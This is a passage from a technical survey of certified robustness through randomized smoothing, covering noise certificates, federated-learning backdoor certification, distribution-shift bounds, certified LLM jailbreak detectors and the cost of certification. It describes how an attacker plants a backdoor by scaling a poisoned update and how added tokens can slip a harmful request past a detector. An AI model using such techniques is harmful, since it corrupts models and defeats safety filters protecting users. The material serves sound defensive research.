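The Laplacian version needs no extra runs of the network, since the certifier can sort the errors already counted by the sign of the noise on each input value. It makes 2d estimates at once, so each must have a smaller failure probability. For an ImageNet image with 100,000 samples, p = 0.9 and evenly split errors, this correction reduces the radius from 2.29b to about 2.15b. The same votes give 1.58b without sorting. A nearly even split is plausible because the network's errors on a photograph probably depend little on the noise in any one pixel, but a network that relied on a few pixels would gain less.

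Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian-smoothed classifier is determined everywhere by its value and all its derivatives at a single point. Exact values of all of these would be enough to compute the true region in which A keeps a majority, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to certificates that use derivatives. Their practical method uses only the first derivative, and they call it a proof of concept. The full derivative theorem does not extend to Laplacian noise, because the corner in the Laplacian density limits how smooth the smoothed classifier is.

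### Curved boundaries and a second noise distribution

For some classifiers, a certificate that uses the first derivative still captures only a small part of the robustness. Suppose the base classifier returns A exactly when a noisy CIFAR-10 image lies within a fixed distance of x, and that p = 0.9 under Gaussian noise. The gradient at x is zero, and using this fact raises the certificate from 1.28σ to 1.64σ. But the smoothed classifier returns A up to a shift of about 10σ, because in 3,072 dimensions a shift in one direction barely changes the length of a typical noise vector, so few noisy copies move beyond the fixed distance.

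*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses this failure in general. It shows that certificates from a single noise distribution can be far smaller than the perfect certificate, which is the true distance to the nearest point where the answer changes, when the decision boundary curves strongly.

Votes under a second noise distribution can reveal the curvature. If the noise is 10% narrower, a half-space classifier with p = 0.9 under the original noise still errs on 7.7% of copies, while the ball-shaped classifier makes practically no errors. Observing no errors under the narrower noise therefore rules out the half-space as a possible worst case. The Neyman-Pearson certificate is then set by the worst classifier that matches both measurements, so it cannot be smaller than the certificate from the first measurement alone.

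*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* proves that enough additional noise distributions bring the certificate as close as desired to the perfect one. Its construction divides the space around x into a grid and queries the classifier with uniform noise on each cell to map the decision regions. This is infeasible in general, since a grid with ten cells per axis has 10^3,072 cells for a CIFAR-10 image. Prior knowledge about the shape of the boundary can drastically reduce the number of distributions needed, but the certificate then no longer holds for every base classifier. Lee and colleagues gave up similar generality when they used the structure of a decision tree to improve certificates against attacks that change a limited number of values.

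### When p itself is not enough

Some systems discard noisy copies that break a rule and count votes among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) shows that the vote shares among the retained copies and σ are then not enough to guarantee any positive radius. The construction uses two half-lines pointing in opposite directions, one for each class, and discards everything between them.

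For example, suppose the noise on a single value is Gaussian with σ = 1. The classifier returns A when the noise is below −3 and B when it is above 4.2, and a filter discards the rest. The filter keeps 0.14% of the copies, and A gets 99% of their votes, so the usual formula would certify a radius of 2.33. But a shift of 0.6 ties the vote, because both half-lines are then 3.6 from the shifted input. Moving the half-lines further out while keeping A's share at 99% makes the shift needed for a tie arbitrarily small.

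Counting the discarded copies makes the certificate valid. Among all copies, A has probability 0.00135 and B has 0.0000133. Cohen and colleagues' formula with p_A and p_B then gives a radius of 0.60, which is where the tie occurs.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* also gives certificates that use the vote shares among retained copies and a number Λ, which compares the spread of those copies with that of unfiltered noise. The KL divergence caused by a shift of length r is then at most Λr²/(2σ²). When Λ = 1, this is the ordinary Gaussian value, so the filter does not change the KL certificate. The paper gives a case where this holds even though the retained region is unbounded and not convex. In the example with two half-lines, the retained copies lie in two distant groups, Λ is about 15, and the KL certificate gives a radius of about 0.46.

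## What else can a bound on divergence certify?

A bound on divergence can certify the average of any bounded score, as long as the attack or accident moves the underlying distribution only a little. The dual problem of Dvijotham and colleagues involves two distributions and a score, with no reference to images or norms, so the distributions can describe the weights of a model, the data a model receives after release, or a sentence with some words hidden. Each new case needs only its own bound on how far the distribution moves.

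### Backdoors in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own data, and the server adds a weighted average of their updates to the model. A dishonest participant can plant a backdoor, which makes the finished model assign the attacker's chosen class to any input containing a small pattern. The attacker adds the pattern to some training examples, changes their labels, and scales up its update so that it outweighs the others.

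In CRFL, a system by Xie and colleagues, the server shrinks the model's weights after each round if their l_2 norm exceeds a limit ρ, then adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to each weight. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on every test input.

The certificate compares the trained model, which may contain a backdoor, with the model that honest participants would have produced. The server never sees that second model, but it can bound the divergence between the two clouds of noisy weights:

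1. In the attack round, a single attacker shifts the weights by at most 2·a·γ·τ·η·q·L·‖δ‖. Here a is the attacker's share of the average, γ the factor by which it multiplies its update, τ the number of local training steps, η the learning rate, q the share of poisoned examples in each batch and ‖δ‖ the l_2 size of the pattern. The constant L limits how fast the training gradient changes with the data.
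2. The KL divergence is the squared shift divided by 2σ².
3. In later rounds, both models go through the same honest processing, so the divergence cannot grow. The clipping and noise multiply it by at most 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 per round.
4. The two models give the same answer if the divergence is at most −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²), the KL limit derived earlier.

In the MNIST experiments, one of the 20 participants is an attacker that multiplies its update by 10, trains for 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and poisons 5% of each batch. If all participants have equal weight, the paper's formula for L bounds the shift at 0.0062 times the size of the pattern. With σ = 0.01, p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, the certificate allows a shift of up to 0.0079, so it covers patterns up to an l_2 size of about 1.3. The pattern in the experiments had size 0.1. A second attacker with the same settings would halve the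 maximum size covered.

Step 3 implies that the radius grows without limit as honest training continues. In the experiments the largest radius did not grow, which Xie and colleagues attribute to rounding errors in Φ. But with ρ = 3 and σ = 0.01, the exact factor is below 1 by only about exp(−45,000), so no feasible number of rounds would noticeably increase the radius.

The treatment of noise also seems to have a gap. The proof uses the noise from training, but the votes come from noise added around the single trained model. If both have the same scale, the certificate still holds, because honest training on a convex loss cannot move two models further apart. However, the formula implies that increasing only the training noise enlarges the radius, which should not happen.

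The other assumptions are restrictive too. All attackers must attack in the same round, and the loss must be convex, so the experiments used logistic regression, a single-layer model, on handwritten characters and loan records. The formula for L also assumes that each input has an l_2 norm of at most 1. A typical MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a norm of about 9, so unless the images were rescaled, the true radius is several times smaller than the formula gives.

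### Shifts in the data a model meets

A model can also fail without an attacker, because the data it is used on differ from the data it was tested on. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the drop in performance without adding noise. The two distributions are those of the old and new data, and the score is the model's loss on an example. The paper measures the shift by the Hellinger distance H, where 1 − H² is the sum of √(pq) over all outcomes. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

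Suppose the model has error rate e on the old data. Writing c for 1 − H², their bound on the error rate after the shift simplifies to

(c√e + √(1 − c²)·√(1 − e))².

The proof treats the square roots of the two densities as vectors of length 1, with c as the cosine of the angle between them. An error rate e corresponds to an angle whose sine is √e, and the shift can increase that angle by at most the angle between the vectors. The bound holds until the sum of the two angles reaches 90 degrees, where the error rate is 100%.

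| Hellinger distance | Worst error rate, starting from 1% | Worst error rate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 32.4% |
| 0.3 | 25.4% | 46.4% |

The f-divergence framework with two outcomes, right and wrong, gives the same numbers, so no better bound is possible from e and H alone. For losses with more than two values, Weber and colleagues use the mean and variance of the loss. They also give a version that needs only a finite test set, and use it to certify an EfficientNet-B7 network on ImageNet and language models on two text benchmarks with 99% confidence.

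The bound can be far too pessimistic when class frequencies change but the inputs within each class stay the same. Suppose ten classes are equally common, the model has a 10% error rate and one class disappears. The Hellinger distance is 0.23 and the bound is 36%, but the error rate cannot exceed 11.1%, which it reaches if the model always classified the missing class correctly. An error rate of 36% would require the inputs the model misclassifies to become 3.6 times as common. Weber and colleagues saw this gap between the bound and the actual error when they drew 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies of CIFAR-10 and a set of Yelp reviews.

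In another test the bound was nearly exact. They coloured the MNIST digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red for training, swapped the colours for testing, and mixed the two sets. The classifier had learned to rely on colour. If it is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, its error rate on a mixture with 10% swapped images is 10%, and the bound is also exactly 10%.

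Most earlier certificates of this kind used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. These certificates need a limit on how sharply the model's loss can change, and in Weber and colleagues' comparison they became looser as networks grew deeper or wider. The Hellinger bound does not depend on the network's size. But Hellinger distance depends only on how much the distributions overlap, so if a new camera leaves a faint trace on every photograph, the distance could be close to 1 and the bound would give no guarantee. The user also has to know the distance, and estimating it from high-dimensional data is largely an open problem.

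### Several noisy looks at one input

Some defences process their input in more than one step and use the result of the first to decide how to carry out the second. To certify them, we need to combine what the steps reveal about the input. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) does this with f-differential privacy, which measures how well anyone could tell two inputs apart. The f here is a curve, unrelated to the convex function in an f-divergence, and we write it as T below.

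Suppose a tester sees one noisy input and must decide whether it came from x or x + δ. The tester answers x + δ with probability α when the input came from x, and answers x with probability β when it came from x + δ. T(α) is the smallest β that any tester can achieve without exceeding α. Always answering x gives α = 0 and β = 1, and allowing a larger α can reduce β.

The base classifier can act as the tester if we read "A" as x and any other class as x + δ. Its α is then 1 − p_A, and its β is the probability of A after the shift, which must be at least T(1 − p_A). The same argument limits the runner-up to 1 − T(p_B). Class A therefore stays ahead as long as

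T(1 − p_A) > 1 − T(p_B).

For Gaussian noise and a shift of l_2 length r, T(α) is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ), which gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues. For Laplacian noise and an l_1 shift of size r, with K = exp(r/b), the bounds from earlier sections give a curve in three pieces:

- 1 − Kα for α up to 1/(2K),
- 1/(4Kα) for α between 1/(2K) and ½,
- (1 − α)/K for α above ½.

The curve carries the same information as the hockey-stick divergences at all thresholds. In the three-region example, the best tester answers x + δ first in the region with the highest likelihood ratio, then in the middle one. The curve runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.1, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4) to (1, 0), with slopes −3, −1.5 and −0.57, the negatives of the likelihood ratios. At α = 0.2, β is 0.55, which is the share of the vote that A keeps when p is 80%.

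A straight line of slope −g that touches the curve from below meets the vertical axis at 1 − D_g, so D_g can be read from the curve. For g = 1.5 the line meets the axis at 0.85, so D_1.5 is 0.15, as before. Conversely, because the curve is convex, the touching lines for all values of g determine it exactly. Lyu and colleagues note that any divergence can be reconstructed from the curve. This follows because every f-divergence is a weighted sum of hockey sticks.

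The curve is useful because the curves of successive steps combine into one for the whole system, even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Two Gaussian looks with scales σ₁ and σ₂ are equivalent to a single look with scale 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). One look at σ = 0.5 can be replaced by two looks at σ = 0.71 without loss, since averaging the two gives noise of scale 0.5 again.

Laplacian noise is less convenient. Two looks at scale 2b each limit the likelihood ratio to exp(r/(2b)), so together they certify at least the radius of one look at scale b, but their average has twice the noise variance of that look. The exact combined curve certifies somewhat more, but it has to be computed numerically.

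Lyu and colleagues defend against l_infinity attacks by looking at the image twice, with Gaussian noise each time. A first network sees a noisy image and gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the original image by these weights, adds fresh noise, and passes a weighted average of both noisy images to the classifier. An attacker who can change each of the d values by r can normally move the image by an l_2 distance of r√d, but the weights shrink that distance, so the second look needs less noise. If the weights keep a quarter of the pixels and remove the rest, the noise scale on the kept pixels halves. This does not help against l_2 or l_1 attacks, because the attacker can put the whole change into the pixels the system keeps.

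The gains depend on how much of the image is irrelevant. When Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images onto 96 × 96 pixel backgrounds, their method's ordinary accuracy at σ = 1 was 56%, compared with 34% for standard smoothing. On the original images, the method did about as well as a fixed set of weights. On photographs of faces, classified by whether the mouth was slightly open, certified accuracy at an l_infinity radius of 0.004, about one intensity step, rose from 45% to 79%. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.001, it rose only from 48.9% to 50.5%.

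*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to a diffusion model that starts from pure noise and uses the input at many steps. Each step can depend on earlier results, as long as the total stays below a limit fixed in advance.

### Text and other discrete inputs

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is not well defined for such inputs. Smoothing therefore hides or replaces tokens at random, and the size of an attack is the number of tokens it changes.

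*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies safety detectors, which score how likely a request is to be harmful and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the noise hides each token independently with probability β, and the attacker changes d tokens. The noisy versions of the original and altered texts can match only if all d of those tokens are hidden, which has probability β^d. The average score p can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d, the total variation between the two distributions of noisy texts. This is the discrete counterpart of the certificate for uniform noise.

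The guarantee is weak unless the noise hides most of the text. With p = 0.99 and a threshold of ½, it covers six changed tokens when β = 0.9 and none when β = 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 extends the guarantee for β = 0.9 to 20 tokens, but the detector then flags more harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues also cover noise that replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. For the same p, this certifies at least as much as hiding tokens, and the difference vanishes as the vocabulary grows. Their method sorts the noisy texts by likelihood ratio, as in the Neyman-Pearson argument, and groups texts with equal ratios to keep the sum manageable. The same method recovers the Gaussian certificate, and the Laplacian certificate for a change to a single value.

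On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, random replacement gave a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. When the attacker could change only tokens in a region added after the request, a detector built on Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B reached an average of 6.41. Chen and colleagues note that 20 added tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger, so much larger guarantees may be impossible for this task. Yet their strongest attack with 20 tokens failed more than 60% of the time against detectors with random noise. They attribute this to the randomness, which makes a successful attack hard to find even when one exists.

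Other work varies what the noise acts on. *CluCERT* (2025) hides some words and replaces them with others of similar meaning, to certify robustness to changes in a few words. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defends against backdoors in a pre-trained language model by adding noise to both the fine-tuning data and the test text. It then takes a vote among several models, each fine-tuned on a different noisy copy of the data.

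An attacker who can change a text and an image together is harder to certify against, because separate guarantees for the two do not combine. Suppose a system hides each token with probability 0.8 and adds Gaussian noise to the image, and p is 0.95. On their own, the text certificate covers two changed tokens and the image certificate covers an l_2 radius of 1.64σ. But both rely on the same margin in the vote. Changing two tokens can lower p to 0.59, and the Gaussian formula then gives a radius of only 0.23σ.

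*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* gives the exact answer by applying the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the product of the two likelihood ratios. In this example it certifies an image radius of 0.64σ alongside the two changed tokens. The radius is larger because the classifier that loses the most votes to the token change is not the one most vulnerable to the image change. The paper applies the certificate to safety filters, for inputs whose text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together.

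## What does a certificate cost to compute, and can the cost be cut?

Standard certification runs the base classifier about 100,000 times per image. On a single graphics card, this took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Nearly all of this time goes into estimating the top-class probability p. Finding only the winning class, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image.

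A researcher certifies a test set once, but a system that relies on certificates for protection has to certify every input as it arrives, because an attacker may already have altered it. Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs are independent, so any number of graphics cards can share them, and each card needs only enough memory to hold the model. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation, and small devices can't share the runs. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, Lin and colleagues needed 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with SqueezeNet, a small network.

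Stopping the sampling early reduces computation and keeps the guarantee. Replacing most or all of the sampling with a faster calculation saves more computation, but weakens the guarantee or loses it.

### What extra samples buy

The number of runs does not depend on the type of noise, but the benefit of extra runs does. For a failure probability a, putting the lower bound for a unanimous vote, a^(1/N), into the Laplacian formula with b = 1 gives the largest radius that N copies can certify:

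−log(2(1 − a^(1/N))).

For large N, 1 − a^(1/N) is close to log(1/a)/N, so using ten times as many copies divides the bound on the error probability by about ten and adds about log 10, or 2.3, to the radius. In the table, a = 0.001 and all three kinds of noise have the same variance.

| Noisy copies, all classified as A | Laplacian, b = 1 | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
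| 1,000 | 4.29 | 3.48 | 2.42 |
| 10,000 | 6.58 | 4.52 | 2.45 |
| 100,000 | 8.89 | 5.39 | 2.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.19 | 6.15 | 2.45 |

Laplacian noise gains the most from extra copies, and uniform noise gains almost nothing after the first thousand.

Extra copies increase the radius much less when the vote isn't nearly unanimous. If A gets 90% of the votes, Laplacian noise certifies a radius of about 1.33 with 1,000 copies, 1.52 with 10,000 and 1.58 with 100,000. Knowing p exactly would give 1.61. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies therefore adds 0.06 to the radius, compared with 2.30 when the vote is unanimous.

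### Stopping when the answer is clear

A user often needs to know only whether the radius is at least some fixed r. For Laplacian noise, this means checking whether p is at least 1 − ½ exp(−r/b). With b = 1, the threshold is 0.816 for a radius of 1 and 0.975 for a radius of 3. A unanimous vote is enough to certify a radius of 1 after 34 copies and a radius of 3 after 275, so 100,000 copies are unnecessary for an image whose p is far from the threshold.

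However, a user cannot recompute the Clopper-Pearson bound after every batch and stop once it is high enough. Each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky run, so the overall failure probability would exceed a. A confidence sequence solves this by giving bounds that all hold together with probability at least 1 − a, whatever the number of samples. One way to build it is to divide a among the checks. Another is to imagine a gambler who bets, at fair odds, that p is above the threshold. If p is not above it, the gambler's money cannot grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/a times the starting amount is at most a. Sampling can stop once the money reaches that amount, and p is then certified to be above the threshold.

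*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) develops both versions. The table gives the average number of copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image has a given l_2 radius, compared with an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues.

| l_2 radius to decide | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adaptive method | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
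| Divided failure probability | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

The betting version took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds per image. The argument is only about estimating p, so it applies equally to Laplacian noise.

In a comparison by Lin and colleagues, the betting version cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of ordinary sampling's at nearly every radius. For l_1, split noise allows an exact count, which gives a comparable saving.

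### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

The method of Lin and colleagues runs the network once on the unaltered image and calculates what the vote would be. Its name comes from the Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with a Gaussian fitted at its peak. It has nothing to do with Laplacian input noise, although Lin and colleagues also test the method with that noise. The calculation has four steps:

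1. Treat everything before the last layer as a function φ that turns the image x into a list of features. Near x, replace φ with a straight-line approximation, φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input.
2. Treat the weights W of the last layer as uncertain, with a Gaussian spread derived from the curvature of the training loss. The logits, which are the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, are then approximately Gaussian. Their mean is Wφ(x), and their covariance combines the input noise, passed through J and W, with the uncertainty in W.
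3. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. If there are K classes and logit k has mean μ_k and variance v_k, the Dirichlet parameter for class k is (1/v_k)(1 − 2/K + exp(μ_k)·S/K²), where S is the sum of exp(−μ_l) over all classes l.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count those in which class A has the highest probability. Turn the count into a lower bound on p with the Clopper-Pearson method, and put the bound into the usual radius formula.

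Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes almost no time compared with running the network. The method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, 11 to 14 times faster than ordinary sampling. On the Raspberry Pi, it cut the time from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds. But it needs the network's derivatives and last-layer weights, so it cannot certify a model available only through an interface.

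The reported accuracy is far above that of sampled certificates. These are the l_2 results on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5.

| Certified accuracy (%) at l_2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, ordinary training | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Sampling, noise training | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, ordinary training | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |

With Laplacian noise, the method reaches 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at an l_1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3.0. On ImageNet the figures are 70.5% and 48.1%. All four are far above those of sampled Laplacian certificates with noise training.

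These certificates do not hold for every base classifier, because they require the calculated p to be no higher than the real one, and the method does not ensure this. The Clopper-Pearson bound accounts only for sampling error in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the Gaussian-based and Dirichlet distributions is at most a constant times the size of the logit covariance, plus smaller terms. However, the constant is unspecified, the result assumes a small covariance, and the radius calculation does not use it. The proof also leaves out the error of the linear approximation. That approximation assumes small noise, but a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 has an l_2 length of about 28.

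The Dirichlet step alone can make the certified radius too large. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, whose logits always add up to zero, and A's logit has mean 1 and variance 1. A then wins with probability 84.1%. The formula gives Dirichlet parameters of 2.10 and 0.28, under which A wins 94.4% of the draws. With Laplacian noise of scale 1, this raises the certified l_1 radius from 1.15 to 2.18. Drawing more lists does not correct the error, because it only makes the estimate of 94.4% more precise. The formula can also underestimate p when the noise moves the logits strongly together, because it ignores correlations between them.

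Laplacian, Gaussian and uniform noise of equal variance also produce the same estimate of p, because the calculation uses only the covariance of the input noise. A real network can respond to them very differently, and Yang and colleagues attributed much of uniform noise's advantage to this difference.

The l_2 results above are strong evidence that the calculated p is wrong for most images. With ordinary training, 100,000 real samples confirmed a majority for the correct class on only 8.4% of images. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified a radius of 1.0 on 75.2%, which requires p to be at least 97.7% at σ = 0.5. If both rows use the same network, as the set-up suggests, then for about two thirds of the images the method calculates p as at least 97.7% when its true value is at most about 50.5%, and the certificates for those images are false.

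The method also returns a class close to the network's ordinary answer on the image without noise, because the Dirichlet parameters depend mainly on that image's logits. Adversarial examples are known to change an ordinary network's answer. Attacking images inside their certified radii would test the method directly, but Lin and colleagues measure only certified accuracy and time. They also found that noise training slightly lowers the method's certified accuracy, whereas it greatly raises that of real smoothing.

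The l_1 figures have no known error rate, whereas a sampled certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.001 for any network, so the two cannot be ranked against each other.

### Guarantees on average

Another way to avoid sampling is to train or tune a substitute that needs less computation, then measure how often it is wrong. *RRISE* trains a copy of the base classifier to predict the vote from the noise-free image, using the counts from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. It then uses a held-out set of images to correct the predictions. For each held-out image, it subtracts a sampled lower bound on p from the predicted p, and it chooses an offset large enough to cover most of these differences. This is conformal calibration, which turns past errors into a guarantee for new inputs from the same source. For a new image, one run of the network predicts p, and subtracting the offset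 gives the value used in the radius formula.

On four image datasets, the share of images that *RRISE* classified correctly and certified at any positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share for ordinary sampling with 10,000 copies. But the comparison allowed both methods a 25% failure probability, far above the usual 0.1%. Preparing the substitute takes so much computation that *RRISE* reduces the total only after 50,000 to 100,000 certified inputs, or about 200,000 compared with adaptive sampling.

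The substitute's guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration images, which is not true of attacked inputs. The substitute takes the image without noise as input, so an attacker may be able to raise its predicted p directly.

Zargarbashi and colleagues designed their proxy certificates, called ProxC, for attacked inputs. The system approves or rejects a prediction at a fixed radius r, and a false approval is one where the attacker has changed the prediction and the system approves it anyway. The guarantee is marginal, which means that the rate of false approvals, averaged over future inputs, is at most a chosen level such as 5%. The calibration works as follows:

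1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive, and run an ordinary sampled certificate at radius r on each. An image that passes cannot lead to a false approval.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the classifier's score for the predicted class. The proxy approves an image if this score is above a threshold.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves images that failed the sampled certificate.

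In step 3, "rarely" has to mean less than 5%, because an attacker can raise the proxy's chance of approving an input. Smoothing limits how much, since the proxy also sees a noisy image. With Gaussian noise, the permitted rate becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). For σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.41% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The calibration rule counts one extra error as a precaution, so with 500 images the measured rate is at least 0.2%. That is above the 0.08% permitted at r = 0.75, so the proxy cannot approve anything at that radius unless it is calibrated on about 1,200 images.

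Laplacian noise would suit this scheme better than Gaussian noise at large l_1 radii. The permitted rate would be 0.05·exp(−r/b), which is 0.25% at r = 3 and b = 1 and requires about 400 images. Gaussian noise of the same variance would require about 12,000.

In use, the system finds the class by a vote over 50 noisy copies and runs the proxy on one more, so it needs 51 runs instead of 2,000. On ImageNet at an l_2 radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for the sampled certificate. At a radius of 0.5, it approved 29.0%, compared with 54.7%. Using 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image recovers some of these lost approvals and makes a radius of 0.75 possible. With a larger network, the proxy then approved 38.9% of images at that radius, compared with 59.8% for the sampled certificate.

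Zargarbashi and colleagues also use the proxy as a filter, running the sampled certificate only on the images the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this took an average of 829 runs per image and certified 72.4% of images, 2.3 points more than sampling alone. The extra images are those that the proxy approved and the sampled certificate would have rejected. Early stopping saves runs without weakening the guarantee, and Zargarbashi and colleagues leave combining it with their method to future work.

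Because the 5% limit applies to the average, a proxy can be wrong every time on certain images or in a certain class, provided those are rare enough. A sampled certificate, by contrast, has a small failure probability for every input, including one chosen by an attacker. The proxy's guarantee assumes that the attacker does not control which original images arrive, so the 5% limit does not hold if someone finds an image on which the proxy errs and submits it repeatedly. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need a full certificate.

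The proxy can be any score, so the estimate of p from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing could be used. Calibrating this estimate against sampled certificates would give it an error rate, which it now lacks, but a poor estimate would lead to few approvals.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", mainly because adversarial examples can have certificates too. A certificate therefore gives no information about whether someone has tampered with an input. In their view, someone running a system learns something reliable only when an input has no certificate.

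Advocates of certification can reply that it is not meant to detect attacks. If the system abstains whenever the certified radius is below r, an attacker who moves an input by at most r can force it to abstain but cannot cause a new error. Zargarbashi and colleagues add that the certificate has to cover the reverse of the attacker's change. If the attacker inserts words into a text, the system has to certify the received text against deletions.

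Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within r. The disagreement is over whether attackers will, and in the physical world they probably won't. A sticker that covers 1% of an ImageNet photograph alters about 1,500 values. If each changes by half its range, the l_1 size of the change is about 750, while 100,000 samples with Laplacian noise of scale 1 can certify a radius of at most 8.9.

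The votes that give an l_1 radius also give an l_2 radius, so certifying against an attacker limited in l_2 norm requires no extra runs. Under Laplacian noise, a change of δ_i to one input value adds at most δ_i²/(2b²) to the KL divergence, so a change of l_2 length s causes a divergence of at most s²/(2b²). With b = 1 and p = 0.9, the KL certificate holds up to a divergence of 0.511, which gives an l_2 radius of 1.01 in any dimension. Converting an l_1 radius of R into an l_2 radius gives only R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet image with the same b and p, this reduces 1.61 to 0.004.

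Cullen and colleagues also worry that the words "certified" and "guarantee" may lead users to drop other protections. They argue that a false sense of security can outweigh the benefit of an improvement. This criticism is about how people describe certificates and doesn't affect the theorems, but it applies strongly to the methods that use less computation. Lin and colleagues use the word "certified" for figures with no known error rate, and a reader who sees these figures in the same table as sampled results can't tell them apart.

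Cullen and colleagues warn that publishing a certified radius helps attackers, who can skip the region where no adversarial example exists and search just outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This helps against attackers who see only the system's answers, but attackers with a copy of the model can compute the radius themselves.
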